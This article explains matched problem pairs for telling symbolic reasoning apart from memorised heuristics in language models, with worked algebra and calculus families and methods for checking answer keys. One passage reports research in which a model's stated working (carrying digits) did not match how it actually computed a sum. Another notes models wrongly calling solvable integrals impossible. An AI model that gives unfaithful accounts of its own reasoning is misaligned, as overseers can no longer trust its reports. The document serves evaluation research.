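# Matched problem variants for testing whether language models reason symbolically or apply memorised heuristics

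## What a matched pair of problems can show that a single score cannot

Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar services, now score highly on most published mathematics tests. Researchers disagree about how far those scores come from working through the mathematics, and how far from recognising a familiar kind of question and applying a remembered method. A matched pair is a small experiment on that disagreement. It consists of two problems that look almost the same and differ in one property, which decides the answer:

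- Solve for x: 3(2x + 5) − 2(2x − 4) = 29
- Solve for x: 3(2x + 5) − 2(3x − 4) = 23

Multiplying out the first equation gives 6x + 15 − 4x + 8 = 29, or 2x + 23 = 29, so x = 3. Multiplying out the second gives 6x + 15 − 6x + 8 = 23. The x terms cancel, leaving 23 = 23, which is true for every x. The school routine (expand, collect, divide by the number in front of x) solves the first equation but requires dividing by zero in the second. A solver working from habit may still write a single number, such as x = 0, or may write "no solution", which would be correct if the right-hand side were 29.

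The surface form of a problem is what a reader can see without solving it, including its wording, notation, length and the size of its numbers. Its hidden structure is the mathematical property that decides the answer or the method, which here is whether the x terms cancel. If c is the number in front of x in the second bracket, the x terms add up to (6 − 2c)x, so they cancel exactly when 6 − 2c = 0. This equation is the decisive condition, and a program can generate thousands of pairs by choosing numbers that do or don't satisfy it. In each pair, the base item is the problem that the familiar method solves (here, x = 3), and the changed item is its near-copy with a different hidden structure. Larger groups built the same way are called matched sets.

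### Why a high score fits both reasoning and recall

Most mathematics tests give a single score, the share of questions a model answers correctly. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) argues that a high score means little without reason to think it predicts performance on related tasks outside the test. In *Beyond Memorization* (2026), models scored 84–90% on familiar exercises in designing finite automata, simple abstract machines that accept or reject strings of symbols. They handled rules about the position of symbols but failed when a problem combined such a rule with one about order. The paper attributes the earlier success to retrieval. But two rules at once may also be harder than one, and the scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

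The crudest form of recall depends on contamination, meaning that the model's training data contains test items or close copies of them. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used test, and had it continue the text. The model reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. On a newer test, it completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

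Reworded copies are harder to detect. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They found equivalents of every problem in one programming test and about three quarters of those in another. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these copies. When they trained models on artificial copies of items from a reasoning test, at roughly the rate they had found in real training data, scores rose by 10 to 11 points even on test items that had no copy in the added data.

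A heuristic is a rule that links surface features of a problem to a method or an answer and is right only in some cases. A model can learn one without having seen the test. For example, the rule "an equation headed 'solve for x' has one number as its solution" would work for a pupil through most of a school textbook.

A shortcut is legitimate where the problem's hidden structure permits it. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, judge whether a technique is valid by the role it plays in the solution. Trying candidate answers, for example, is valid if the candidates cover every possibility, but not if the solver stops at the first one that fits. Using a panel of language models as judge, they estimated that invalid shortcuts produced between 8.2% and 44.1% of the correct answers that eleven models gave to hard science and mathematics problems. On easy problems, the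 panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions. The panel agreed with human experts about three quarters of the time and missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged.

One of their examples suggests how hard such verdicts can be to reach. A model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product, and it searched numerically near the sixth root of that number. Ren and colleagues count this as an invalid shortcut. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so six primes with the right product must be the answer. The objection can only be that the problem was meant to test some other skill.

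Reading a model's working does not settle whether it reasoned symbolically or applied a memorised heuristic either. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but those steps may not be how the model reached the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. Internally, the model added 36 and 59 by combining ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it had found the sum, it described carrying digits and did not mention the lookup.

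### The pair as a controlled experiment

A matched pair lets researchers distinguish reasoning from recall without judging the model's working, because the two predict different answers. A controlled experiment changes one factor and holds the others fixed. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, point out that GSM8K, a popular fixed collection of school problems, does not allow this. In a matched pair, the hidden structure changes while the surface form stays as close to constant as the mathematics allows. A model that works from the mathematics should answer both problems correctly, provided both are within its ability. A model that relies on surface form should treat the two alike and get one of them wrong, often with an answer the researcher can predict. Any harder test would lower an average score, but answering x = 3 to the first equation above and x = 0 to the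 second requires a more specific cause.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, ran this experiment with 30 popular riddles and 30 near-copies from which they had removed the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the copy, he leaves on Monday, which needs no explanation. Nine recent models answered 84.9% of the riddles and 50.7% of the copies correctly. A hundred adults answered 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the copies correctly, which makes it hard to argue that the models did worse on the copies because the copies were harder.

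One of the 30 pairs is arithmetic and has the same contrast as the opening equations. Adding a number to itself and then dividing by 2 always gives the original number, whereas adding it to itself and then multiplying by 4 does so only if the number is 0.

Fascendini and colleagues also measured memorisation by testing how well each model could complete a riddle from its first 40%. Models that had memorised a riddle better had higher odds of answering it correctly (a factor of 1.43) but lower odds of answering the copy correctly (a factor of 0.76). General ability should help on both, so the opposite effects are the study's strongest evidence that the models relied on memory. All nine models answered without an extended reasoning mode, in which a model works at length before replying, so the result concerns quick answers.

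### Four outcomes and what each leaves open

| Base item | Changed item | What the outcome suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model's method responds to the hidden structure | Training may have covered both kinds of problem, each with its own heuristic |
| Right | Wrong | The model applied the familiar method where it does not work | The changed item may be harder, or its answer key may be wrong |
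| Wrong | Right | The model expected a trick, or knows the unusual case better | The model may have slipped in the arithmetic of the base item |
| Wrong | Wrong | The problem type is beyond the model, or the notation confused it | Whether the model would reason or recall on easier problems of the same type |

Any of the four outcomes can occur by chance. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may pass a pair on one run and fail it on the next, and distinguishing a real gap from noise requires many pairs and some statistics. A wrong answer can also help identify the error behind it. If a model answers x = 7 to the equation that is true for every x, it has probably made a slip in its working, while "no solution" suggests that it cancelled the x terms correctly and then misinterpreted what was left.

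A model trained on many trick questions might produce the third row by answering "every x" to both of the opening equations. It would then get half of all items right while ignoring the difference being tested. Researchers therefore often report a pair score, the share of pairs in which the model answers both members correctly. If the two correct answers in every pair differ, a model that gives the same answer to both members has a pair score of zero.

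### Where the method came from

Matched problem variants descend most directly from tests of language. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied how models decide whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. A model could get the first pair right merely because the second sentence reuses the words of the first. In a standard training set, 2,158 examples supported that heuristic and 261 contradicted it. McCoy and colleagues specified three such heuristics in advance and built a test set, HANS, in which the heuristics gave the right answer for half the items and the wrong answer for the other half. Four models were almost always right on the first half, but most of their scores on the second were under 10%, where guessing would give 50%. Crowd workers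 scored 75% and 77% on the two halves, so unequal difficulty was not the cause. Adding 30,000 similarly constructed examples to the training data fixed most of the failure, which also means that a published test set becomes less informative once developers train on it.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, turned the idea into a general procedure. They took it from linguistics, where a minimal pair is two words that differ in a single sound and in meaning. Specialists made small edits to questions from ten existing tests, usually changing the right answer. They worked without consulting a model so that the edits would not target one system's particular weaknesses. On DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, a leading model scored 79.9 on the original questions and 54.2 on the edited ones. It answered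 every question in a set correctly, including the original, in only 39.0% of sets. The researchers called this measure contrast consistency, and the pair score is the same measure for sets of two. When they took four of the tests themselves, they scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited questions than on the originals. They acknowledged that although failing a contrast set reveals a fault, passing one cannot prove that there is none, since nobody can test every possible edit.

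Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, applied the approach to school arithmetic. They first deleted the question from each test problem and left only the story. The best model still produced the expected answer for 64.4% of the problems in one collection and 77.7% in another. Results from a deliberately limited model, which could not use word order, hint at how this was possible. That model associated the word "every" with multiplication, so it correctly answered 24 when a problem described 3 letters at every one of 8 houses and asked for the total. When the problem still put 3 letters at every house but gave the total as 24 and asked for the number of houses, the model multiplied again and answered 72.

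Patel and colleagues then wrote SVAMP, 1,000 variations on 100 seed problems. Some variations change what the question asks, others change the reasoning the story requires, and others only rearrange the text or add irrelevant facts. The best model scored 43.8%, against 82.2% on the collection that supplied the seeds. The models tested were small, specialised systems, and the figures do not apply to the models of 2026. Later tests kept the distinction between edits that change the solution method and edits that do not.

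### Four designs

Two problems may be worded almost identically but need different techniques, or look unrelated but need the same one. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), a study of how well systems find problems that share a method, warns its judges of both cases. Current tests use four designs.

- The surface changes and the method stays. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each in 50 ways with new names and numbers. These are surface-only variants, and a model that reasons should do about equally well on all of them.
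- A quick route exists in one member only. The sum 387 × 46 + 387 × 54 is 387 × 100, or 38,700. In 387 × 46 + 378 × 54 two digits have changed places, the common factor is gone, and the answer is 38,214. Long multiplication works for both, so the pair tests whether a model takes the shortcut when it is there and leaves it alone when it is not.
- The familiar method fails in one member. The opening equations belong here: dividing by the number in front of x solves one and is impossible in the other.
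- The truth value flips. Both members ask a yes-or-no question, and a minimal edit turns the yes into a no. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) does this with logical formulas, where the question is whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. Its measure of joint correctness was near 1 for small formulas. For models without a reasoning mode it typically fell below 0.2 once the size parameter reached 25, while their plain accuracy stayed around 50%. Independent coin flips would get a quarter of the pairs right, so a figure under 0.2 points to models that tend to give both members the same answer.

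## Building problems in which coefficients cancel

Several of these designs need problems in which some quantity comes out as exactly zero. Someone who writes such problems by hand will produce few of them and will get some wrong. Generating them by program, from the decisive condition, takes five steps:

1. Choose a family of problems, meaning a fixed template with adjustable numbers.
2. Solve the template with letters in place of the numbers. Look for an expression that the solution divides by, or that multiplies a whole term of the answer. Setting that expression to zero gives the decisive condition.
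3. Draw numbers that satisfy the condition, and then numbers of the same size that do not, changing as few as possible.
4. Put both sets of numbers into the same template, with the same instructions about how to answer.
5. Verify both answers exactly, by a route that does not repeat the derivation in step 2.

The equation in the opening section, for example, has the template p(qx + s) − t(cx − u) = r, which expands to (pq − tc)x + ps + tu = r. A solver would next divide by pq − tc, which is impossible when pq = tc. With the numbers used earlier (p = 3, q = 2, s = 5, t = 2, u = 4), this happens when c = 3, and the x terms cancel. If the right side is 23, every x is a solution, as before. If it is 20, the equation reduces to 23 = 20, which is false, so there is no solution.

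Changing two digits gives a matched set of four:

| Equation | Right side 23 | Right side 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3(2x + 5) − 2(2x − 4) = … | x = 0 | x = −3/2 |
| 3(2x + 5) − 2(3x − 4) = … | every x | no solution |

Each digit appears in two of the four equations, so a model can't infer the answer from any single digit. To get the bottom row right, it has to detect that the x terms cancel and then judge whether the remaining statement about numbers is true or false. The routine taught in school instead turns 0x = 0 into x = 0, which is the correct answer to the equation directly above. It may also turn 0x = −3 into x = −3 if the solver treats a missing coefficient as 1.

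The other three families come from calculus. All four are illustrations of the method and have no published model scores.

### A limit that depends on one fraction

Both members ask what happens to an expression as x approaches 0:

- Base item: (sin x − x + x³/6) / x⁵
- Changed item: (sin x − x + x³/5) / x⁵

Near 0, sin x equals x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 and so on, with ever higher powers of x (its Taylor series). Write k for the number under x³. The x terms cancel, and the top of the fraction becomes (1/k − 1/6)x³ + x⁵/120 plus terms in x⁷ and above. Dividing by x⁵ leaves

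(1/k − 1/6)/x² + 1/120 + terms that shrink to 0.

The limit is finite only if 1/k − 1/6 = 0, so the decisive condition is k = 6. The base item meets it and has the limit 1/120. The changed item has k = 5, which leaves 1/5 − 1/6 = 1/30, and 1/(30x²) grows without bound as x approaches 0.

A model has to carry the series as far as x⁵ and check whether the x³ terms cancel. It can skip that check by using either of two remembered methods, each of which fails on a different item in the pair. L'Hôpital's rule allows a solver to replace the numerator and denominator of a fraction by their derivatives as long as both tend to 0. Applying it five times turns the base item into (cos x)/120, which gives the right answer, 1/120. In the changed item, the numerator after three applications is 6/5 − cos x, which tends to 1/5, while the denominator, 60x², still tends to 0, so the rule no longer applies and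 the fraction diverges. A solver that applies the rule five times out of habit gets (cos x)/120 again and wrongly answers 1/120, because the fifth derivatives of x³/5 and x³/6 are both 0.

The other habit is to replace sin x by x whenever x is small. That leaves x³/6 over x⁵ in the base item and x³/5 over x⁵ in the changed item. Both diverge, so this solver gets the changed item right but the base item wrong, and neither habit gets both items right.

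Replacing sin x with sin(mx) adds a second adjustable number, which allows more variants. As x → 0, the expression (sin(mx) − mx + hx³)/x⁵ has a finite limit only if h = m³/6, and the limit is then m⁵/120. For m = 2, the fraction is (sin 2x − 2x + 4x³/3)/x⁵ and the limit is 4/15. Changing the 4 in 4x³/3 to a 5 makes the fraction diverge.

### An integral that is elementary only when a = 2b

- Base item: ∫ (2x² + 1) e^(x²) dx
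- Changed item: ∫ (2x² + 3) e^(x²) dx

An elementary function can be written as a finite formula using powers, roots, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions and their inverses. Textbooks often cite e^(x²) as a function whose integral is not elementary. Multiplying it by ax² + b makes the integral elementary for some values of a and b, and the problem is to find those values.

The tool is Liouville's theorem, which limits what an elementary integral can look like. As Barket, England and Gerhard (2023), in *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions*, state it, the integral of f, if elementary, is v₀ + c₁ log v₁ + c₂ log v₂ and so on, where the c's are constants and the v's come from the same class of functions as f. When f is a polynomial times e^(x²), a standard consequence is that the logarithms drop out. The integral must then be p(x) e^(x²), where p is a polynomial or a ratio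 of polynomials. The derivative of p e^(x²) is (p′ + 2xp) e^(x²), so the problem comes down to finding a p with

p′ + 2xp = ax² + b.

Suppose first that p had a denominator. Near a point s where the denominator vanishes, p would grow like 1/(x − s)ⁿ and p′ like 1/(x − s)ⁿ⁺¹. Nothing else in the equation grows that fast, so nothing could cancel it, and p must be a polynomial. If p has degree n, then 2xp has degree n + 1 and p′ has a lower degree. The right side has degree 2, so n = 1 and p = mx + k for some numbers m and k. Substituting gives

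2mx² + 2kx + m = ax² + b.

Comparing coefficients gives 2m = a, k = 0 and m = b. The two equations for m agree only if a = 2b.

The base item has a = 2 and b = 1, so p = x and the integral is x e^(x²), plus a constant. In the changed item, m would have to be 1 and 3 at once. Since 2x² + 3 = (2x² + 1) + 2, the integral is x e^(x²) + 2∫e^(x²) dx, and the last term is not elementary. Computer algebra systems such as SymPy or Mathematica, which manipulate formulas exactly, may write that term as √π erfi(x). Mathematicians define erfi by this same integral, so the question has to ask for an answer in elementary functions.

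On the changed item, a solver who guesses that the answer is a constant times x e^(x²) will get x e^(x²) by matching only the x² terms, or 3x e^(x²) by matching only the constants. A solver who has only learnt that e^(x²) cannot be integrated will correctly call the changed item impossible, but will wrongly say the same of the base item.

### An integral from which the arctangent disappears

- Base item: ∫ (x² − 1)/(x² + 1)² dx
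- Changed item: ∫ (x² − 2)/(x² + 1)² dx

The integral of (ax² + b)/(x² + 1)² has the form A·x/(x² + 1) + B·arctan x, plus a constant. The derivative of x/(x² + 1) is (1 − x²)/(x² + 1)², and that of arctan x is 1/(x² + 1), or (x² + 1)/(x² + 1)². The derivative of the whole expression therefore has the numerator (B − A)x² + (B + A). Matching this with ax² + b gives A = (b − a)/2 and B = (a + b)/2, so the arctangent term disappears exactly when a + b = 0.

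For the base item, A = −1 and B = 0, so the integral is −x/(x² + 1) + C. For the changed item, A = −3/2 and B = −1/2, so the integral is −3x/(2(x² + 1)) − (1/2) arctan x + C.

The same general method solves both items, and a model only has to carry it through and check whether B is zero. Errors come from expecting a certain kind of answer. A solver who remembers the neat result will give −x/(x² + 1) for the changed item, or −2x/(x² + 1) after matching only the constant. A solver who associates x² + 1 in a denominator with the arctangent may include an arctangent term in the answer to the base item.

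### Why random numbers seldom cancel

A test author could also fill a template with random numbers, but these seldom produce the special case. In the table below, every adjustable number is a whole number from 1 to 9.

| Template | Decisive condition | Draws that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| p(qx + s) − t(cx − u) = r | pq = tc | 209 of 6,561 (3.2%) |
| (sin x − x + (p/q)x³)/x⁵ | p/q = 1/6 | 1 of 81 (1.2%) |
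| (ax² + b) e^(x²) | a = 2b | 4 of 81 (4.9%) |
| (ax² − b)/(x² + 1)² | a = b | 9 of 81 (11.1%) |

In the exponential family, the four single-digit draws that satisfy a = 2b are (2, 1), (4, 2), (6, 3) and (8, 4). A model that answered "not elementary" every time would therefore score 95% on a test made of all 81 single-digit draws. Such draws are even rarer when the numbers can be larger. With a and b from 1 to 99, only 49 of 9,801 draws, or 0.5%, satisfy the condition.

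Some generators deliberately exclude equations in which the x terms cancel. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, draw the four integers in ax + b = cx + d from −10 to 10 and reject every draw with a = c. Without that rule, the x terms would cancel in one equation in 21, and one in 441 would be true for every x. They were studying how models grade worked solutions and wanted each equation to have a single answer. Their equations therefore cannot be used to test whether a model notices a cancellation.

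Collections of integrals have a related gap. Barket and colleagues describe three methods Lample and Charton used to produce training examples for a neural network that integrates. The first generates a random expression and integrates it with software, which often fails because a typical random expression has no elementary integral. The second generates an answer and differentiates it to get the problem. The third combines known integrals using integration by parts. All three keep only problems that have an elementary integral, so the network is never trained on a problem whose correct answer is "none".

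Cancellation within the expression is also rare. In a sequel, *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions*, Barket, England and Gerhard (2024) cite the integral of sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)). The expression equals 1, so its integral is x, although it looks hard to integrate. They judge random generators extremely unlikely to produce anything like it.

Solving the decisive condition directly avoids waiting for suitable coefficients to turn up by chance. Barket and colleagues did this in their 2023 paper, though to make training data rather than matched pairs. They fix a fraction's denominator, leave unknown coefficients in the numerator, work out what conditions those coefficients must satisfy for the integral to be elementary, and only then choose values. One of their results implies that a(x)/(log x + 1), where a(x) is a ratio of polynomials, has an elementary integral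 only if a(x) is a constant divided by x. So 1/(x(log x + 1)) integrates to log(log x + 1), while 1/(log x + 1), which looks simpler, has no elementary integral.

The same paper treats expressions that differ only in their coefficients as near-duplicates, which can let training examples leak into a test. That worry is sensible for a training set, but in the exponential family, (2, 1) and (2, 3) differ only in a coefficient, and only one of them has an elementary integral.

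The numbers that break the condition need as much care as those that satisfy it. The condition a = 2b forces a to be even and larger than b. If the changed items come from unrestricted draws, many will have an odd a or a large b, and a model could separate the two sets by those features alone. Pairing the same numbers differently avoids this. The four cancelling draws use 2, 4, 6 and 8 for a, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 for b. Regrouped as (2, 2), (4, 3), (6, 4) and (8, 1), they all break the condition, and every value of a and of b occurs equally often in both sets.

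### How the form of the answer can reveal the case

The instructions have to be identical in both members of a pair and allow for every case, because their wording can reveal which case applies even when the numbers are well matched. "Find the value of x" implies that there is one value. The phrase "or state that no solution exists" reveals the answer if it appears only in problems that have no solution. For the exponential family, the instructions might be "Give the integral in elementary functions, or write NONE if there is no such formula."

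*Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) is a collection of automatically generated training problems. Its generator starts from a system of linear equations with a known solution and scrambles it by adding multiples of the equations to one another. In some systems it then adds a contradictory equation or deletes an existing one. The example prompt asks for the value of one unknown and tells the model to write "No solution" or "Multiple solutions" if there is no unique value.

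The systems can still reveal the case, however. In the published example the equations are X1 + 13 = 0 and X3 − 21 = 0, and the model has to find X2, which appears in neither. Deleting an equation can also leave fewer equations than unknowns, which anyone can see by counting. That does no harm in a varied training collection, but a matched set has to keep the count fixed. These three systems do so:

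- x + 2y = 5 and 3x + 5y = 14 have the single solution x = 3, y = 1.
- x + 2y = 5 and 3x + 6y = 15 have infinitely many solutions, because the second equation is three times the first.
- x + 2y = 5 and 3x + 6y = 14 have none.

An instruction that mentions special cases also has a drawback, since it cues the model to look for them. A model that would otherwise have divided by zero may check for cancellation if the prompt contains the words "no solution". The test then measures whether the model can recognise the case when warned, not whether it would do so unprompted. The arctangent family avoids this problem because both of its integrals have ordinary formulas as answers, so the instruction "integrate" suits both. In the limit family, a prompt can ask how the expression behaves as x approaches 0, which does not imply that the limit is finite.

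### Verifying both answers

An error in the answer key would look exactly like a model's failure on one member of a pair, so step 5 requires an independent check. The check is short for these families. With c = 3 and right side 23, the equation is true for every x if 3(2x + 5) − 2(3x − 4) − 23 is always zero. This expression has degree at most 1, so it is zero everywhere if it is zero at two different values of x. At x = 0 it is 15 + 8 − 23 = 0, and at x = 1 it is 21 + 2 − 23 = 0, so the equation is true for every x.

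The integrals can also be checked by differentiating the answers and comparing polynomials. The derivative of x e^(x²), divided by e^(x²), is 2x² + 1. The derivative of −x/(x² + 1), multiplied by (x² + 1)², is x² − 1. For the limits, a program can compute the series with exact fractions.

Larger items may contain many variables and nested brackets, and multiplying them out can produce an enormous number of terms. Polynomial identity testing is the problem of deciding whether two polynomial expressions are equal for all values of their variables. A faster way to do this is to substitute random numbers into the difference between the expressions and check whether the result is zero. A non-zero result proves that the expressions differ, but a zero is only evidence that they are equal. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the probability of getting zero when the expressions differ.

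*Simple generators of rational function fields* (2026) states the lemma for a polynomial of degree d that is not identically zero. If each variable takes a random value from a set S, the polynomial is zero with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the number of values in the set. For degree 6 and a million possible values per variable, the chance of error is at most 6 in a million per trial. Two independent trials lower that bound to 36 in a trillion.

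With one variable, the bound holds because a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so at most d of the values in S can give zero. For more variables, the proof adds them one at a time. Suppose the highest power of x in the polynomial is xⁱ. Its coefficient is a polynomial in the other variables, of degree at most d − i, and is zero with probability at most (d − i)/|S|. If the coefficient is not zero, fixing the other variables leaves a polynomial of degree i in x alone, which gives zero with probability at most i/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|.

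Degree here means total degree, the largest sum of exponents in any one term. Atserias and Tzameret (2024), in *Feasibly Constructive Proof of Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, use the highest power of any single variable, multiplied by the number of variables. For x⁶ + y + z, with a million possible values for each variable, total degree gives a bound of 6 in a million and their version gives 18 in a million. They trace the Schwartz-Zippel lemma back to Øystein Ore in 1922.

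A pair of identities shows the bound at work:

- (a² + b²)(x² + y²) = (ax − by)² + (ay + bx)²
- (a² + b²)(x² + y²) = (ax − by)² + (ay − bx)²

The upper equation is true for all numbers. In the lower one, a plus sign has become a minus, and the two sides differ by 4abxy, a polynomial of degree 4. If each letter takes a random whole number from 0 to 999,999, the difference is zero only when at least one letter is 0, which happens about 4 times in a million, almost exactly the bound. Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, suggest giving such questions to AI models as a yes-or-no task. Software like SymPy could generate many of them, with adjustable size, depth and degree. Changing a sign is an easy way to make the true and false items near-copies, though their proposal does not require this.

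The guarantee does not extend to formulas in general. The function sin(πx) is zero at every whole number, so a test with random whole numbers would never show that it is nonzero elsewhere. Other kinds of formula need their own proven bounds. *Identity Testing for Circuits with Exponentiation Gates* (Li and Wu, 2025) proves one for sums in which polynomials multiply exponentials of polynomial ratios. If the sum has k terms and the polynomials have degree d, a test with random values from a set S errs with probability at most 8dk²/|S|. With two terms, degree 2 and a million values, the bound is 64 in a million.

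Li and Wu's bound assumes that the tester can tell exactly whether a value is zero. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds, and they consider it unsatisfactory for this purpose. In the base item of the limit family, for example, the numerator at x = 0.0001 is about 8 × 10⁻²³, while standard double-precision arithmetic stores numbers near 0.0001 in steps of about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰. The rounding error can therefore be many times larger than the numerator, and a program that tries ever smaller values of x to confirm the limit will get meaningless results.

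Extra digits help, but it can be hard to know how many are enough. *Calcium* (2020), a paper on software for exact computation, gives the example exp(−e^(−e^N)), which never equals 1 but, for N = 10, agrees with 1 to more than 9,500 decimal places. The paper also describes a procedure for deciding whether two numbers built from exponentials and logarithms are equal. The procedure always finishes if Schanuel's conjecture about such numbers is true, but would run forever on a counterexample to the conjecture.

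According to *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* (2025), a history of the field, Richardson showed in the late 1960s that no algorithm can always decide whether an expression containing ln 2, π, exponentials, sines and absolute values equals zero.

Practical software can fail on much simpler expressions. *Reliability of Checking an Answer Given by a Mathematical Expression* (2016) reports that one computer algebra system could not determine whether 2^x equals e^(x log 2), although the two are equal by definition. *Undecidable problems* (2012) mentions automatic homework graders as programs that need to determine whether two expressions define the same function. A program that marks a model's answers needs to do the same. Problem families whose answers reduce to polynomials avoid this difficulty.

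Random evaluation can show that a proposed integral is wrong, but it cannot confirm that no elementary integral exists, because that is a claim about all elementary formulas. A computer algebra system's failure to find one also proves little. Barket and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper that Maple tries up to eleven methods in turn and returns the integral unevaluated if none succeeds, so an unevaluated integral shows only that Maple could not find an answer. The answer key for the changed item in the exponential family therefore depends on the proof that a must equal 2b, and a second person should check that proof.

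### Similar errors in published tests

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave nine models the 317 graduate-level definite integrals in *INTEGRALBENCH* and asked for both a formula and a number. The models occasionally made the mistake of declaring a solvable integral impossible, replying "No simple closed-form solution" to a problem with a known formula. In the paper's example, the model's own number was 1.7724538509, which is √π to ten decimal places.

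Tang and colleagues attribute such replies to caution, perhaps because training taught the models to avoid a wrong formula. A model could also give the same reply by misapplying a remembered fact. For example, the function e^(−x²) has no elementary integral, yet the area under its whole curve is exactly √π. Someone who remembers that the function "cannot be integrated" and applies this to the area would report no closed form, but might still compute the number correctly. One problem cannot distinguish these explanations. In the exponential family, a cautious model and one that has memorised a rule about e^(x²) would both answer NONE to both members. A pair with a less well-known function, such as 1/(log x + 1) and its partner, could help distinguish them, since the rule about e^(x²) does not apply there.

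The marking in INTEGRALBENCH also shows why an answer key should be independent of the model. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, got the number right in at least one of three attempts on 50.16% of problems, and the formula on 56.15%. Every model scored higher on formulas, and Tang and colleagues conclude that models are better at manipulating symbols than at evaluating them. But under the rule they describe, a formula counts as valid if it agrees with the model's own number. A wrong formula would pass if the model also gave the matching wrong number, which might account for part of the difference.

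A model can also favour a familiar method when it judges someone else's work. Mazdarani and Toxtli gave three open models (GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning) worked solutions to linear equations and asked whether every step was valid. For 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, the usual solution begins by subtracting 2x from both sides. An unusual but correct one begins by doubling both sides, to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10. The models accepted 92% to 98% of the correct solutions that used the usual method, but only 15% to 24% of the correct solutions that used an unusual one.

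Among solutions with a detour, GPT-OSS 20B wrongly rejected 75.6% of the correct ones and rightly rejected about 72% of those with an error. It therefore hardly distinguished good algebra from bad, and seems to have been reacting to the unfamiliar route. Its accuracy on the faulty solutions alone would have made it look fairly competent. Further training on 4,000 examples with explanations raised its acceptance of correct detours to 94.7%. It then caught more of the errors that led to a wrong final answer (79.4%), but fewer of the errors in solutions that still reached the correct answer (56.7%).

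Neural networks built specifically for integration have shown a similar weakness. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (2021) found that small changes to a problem could make Lample and Charton's network fail, even though it was almost perfect on its own test set. *AlphaIntegrator* (2024) repeated some of these tests on a newer system, multiplying functions such as cosine, and the expressions inside them, by random whole numbers. These changes don't make any coefficients cancel, and the new problems need no new idea. For example, the integral of cos x is sin x, and the integral of 7 cos(3x) is (7/3) sin(3x).

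## Variants that change the surface and keep the method

Studies of matched pairs need surface changes, such as replacing cos x with 7 cos(3x), as a control. If new names or numbers alone lower a model's score, a low score on problems with a different hidden structure may be due to the problems being new to the model rather than to their structure.

One safeguard is to give each pair a third member. For the opening equations, it could look like this:

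- Base item: 3(2x + 5) − 2(2x − 4) = 29, where x = 3
- Surface-only variant: 4(2y + 3) − 3(2y − 5) = 33, where y = 3
- Changed item: 3(2x + 5) − 2(3x − 4) = 23, which is true for every x

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model solves 95% of the base items, 85% of the surface-only variants and 70% of the changed items. Accuracy drops 25 points between the base and changed items, but 10 of those points are lost even when the method stays the same, so only the other 15 can count as evidence about structure. This subtraction is rough because it assumes that the two effects add up. If the model had also solved only 70% of the surface-only variants, its failures on the changed items would provide no evidence about structure.

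Whether a change keeps the method is partly a matter of judgement. Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026) explain the rule they used in *ASyMOB*, a test of university-level algebra and calculus, with the integral of x²eˣ, which a student would solve by integrating by parts. They allow eˣ to become e^(Fx), where F is a constant, because the same technique still works, but they do not allow x² to become x^(2B), because the answer then involves the incomplete gamma function and takes other skills to find. Even the allowed change creates more chances for mistakes, since the answer grows from eˣ(x² − 2x + 2) to e^(Fx)(F²x² − 2Fx + 2)/F³. A surface-only variant can therefore be harder than its original, and most disputes about these tests are about whether the variants are in fact harder.

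### New names and numbers in school problems

GSM-Symbolic is a widely discussed test of this kind, with 100 templates and 50 fillings of each. To make a template, Mirzadeh and colleagues marked the names and numbers in a GSM8K question as variables, gave each a range, and added conditions, such as that a division must give a whole number. They read ten samples from every template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved. In 2024 they tested 25 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Each model received 50 scores, one per filling, and a score on the 100 original questions.

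Most models did better on the original GSM8K questions than on the variants. Google's Gemma2-9b-it scored 87% on the originals and averaged 79.1% on the variants. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o's score barely changed (95% to 94.9%). Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied with the particular names and numbers used, and Gemma2-9B's best and worst results were more than 12 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that current models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

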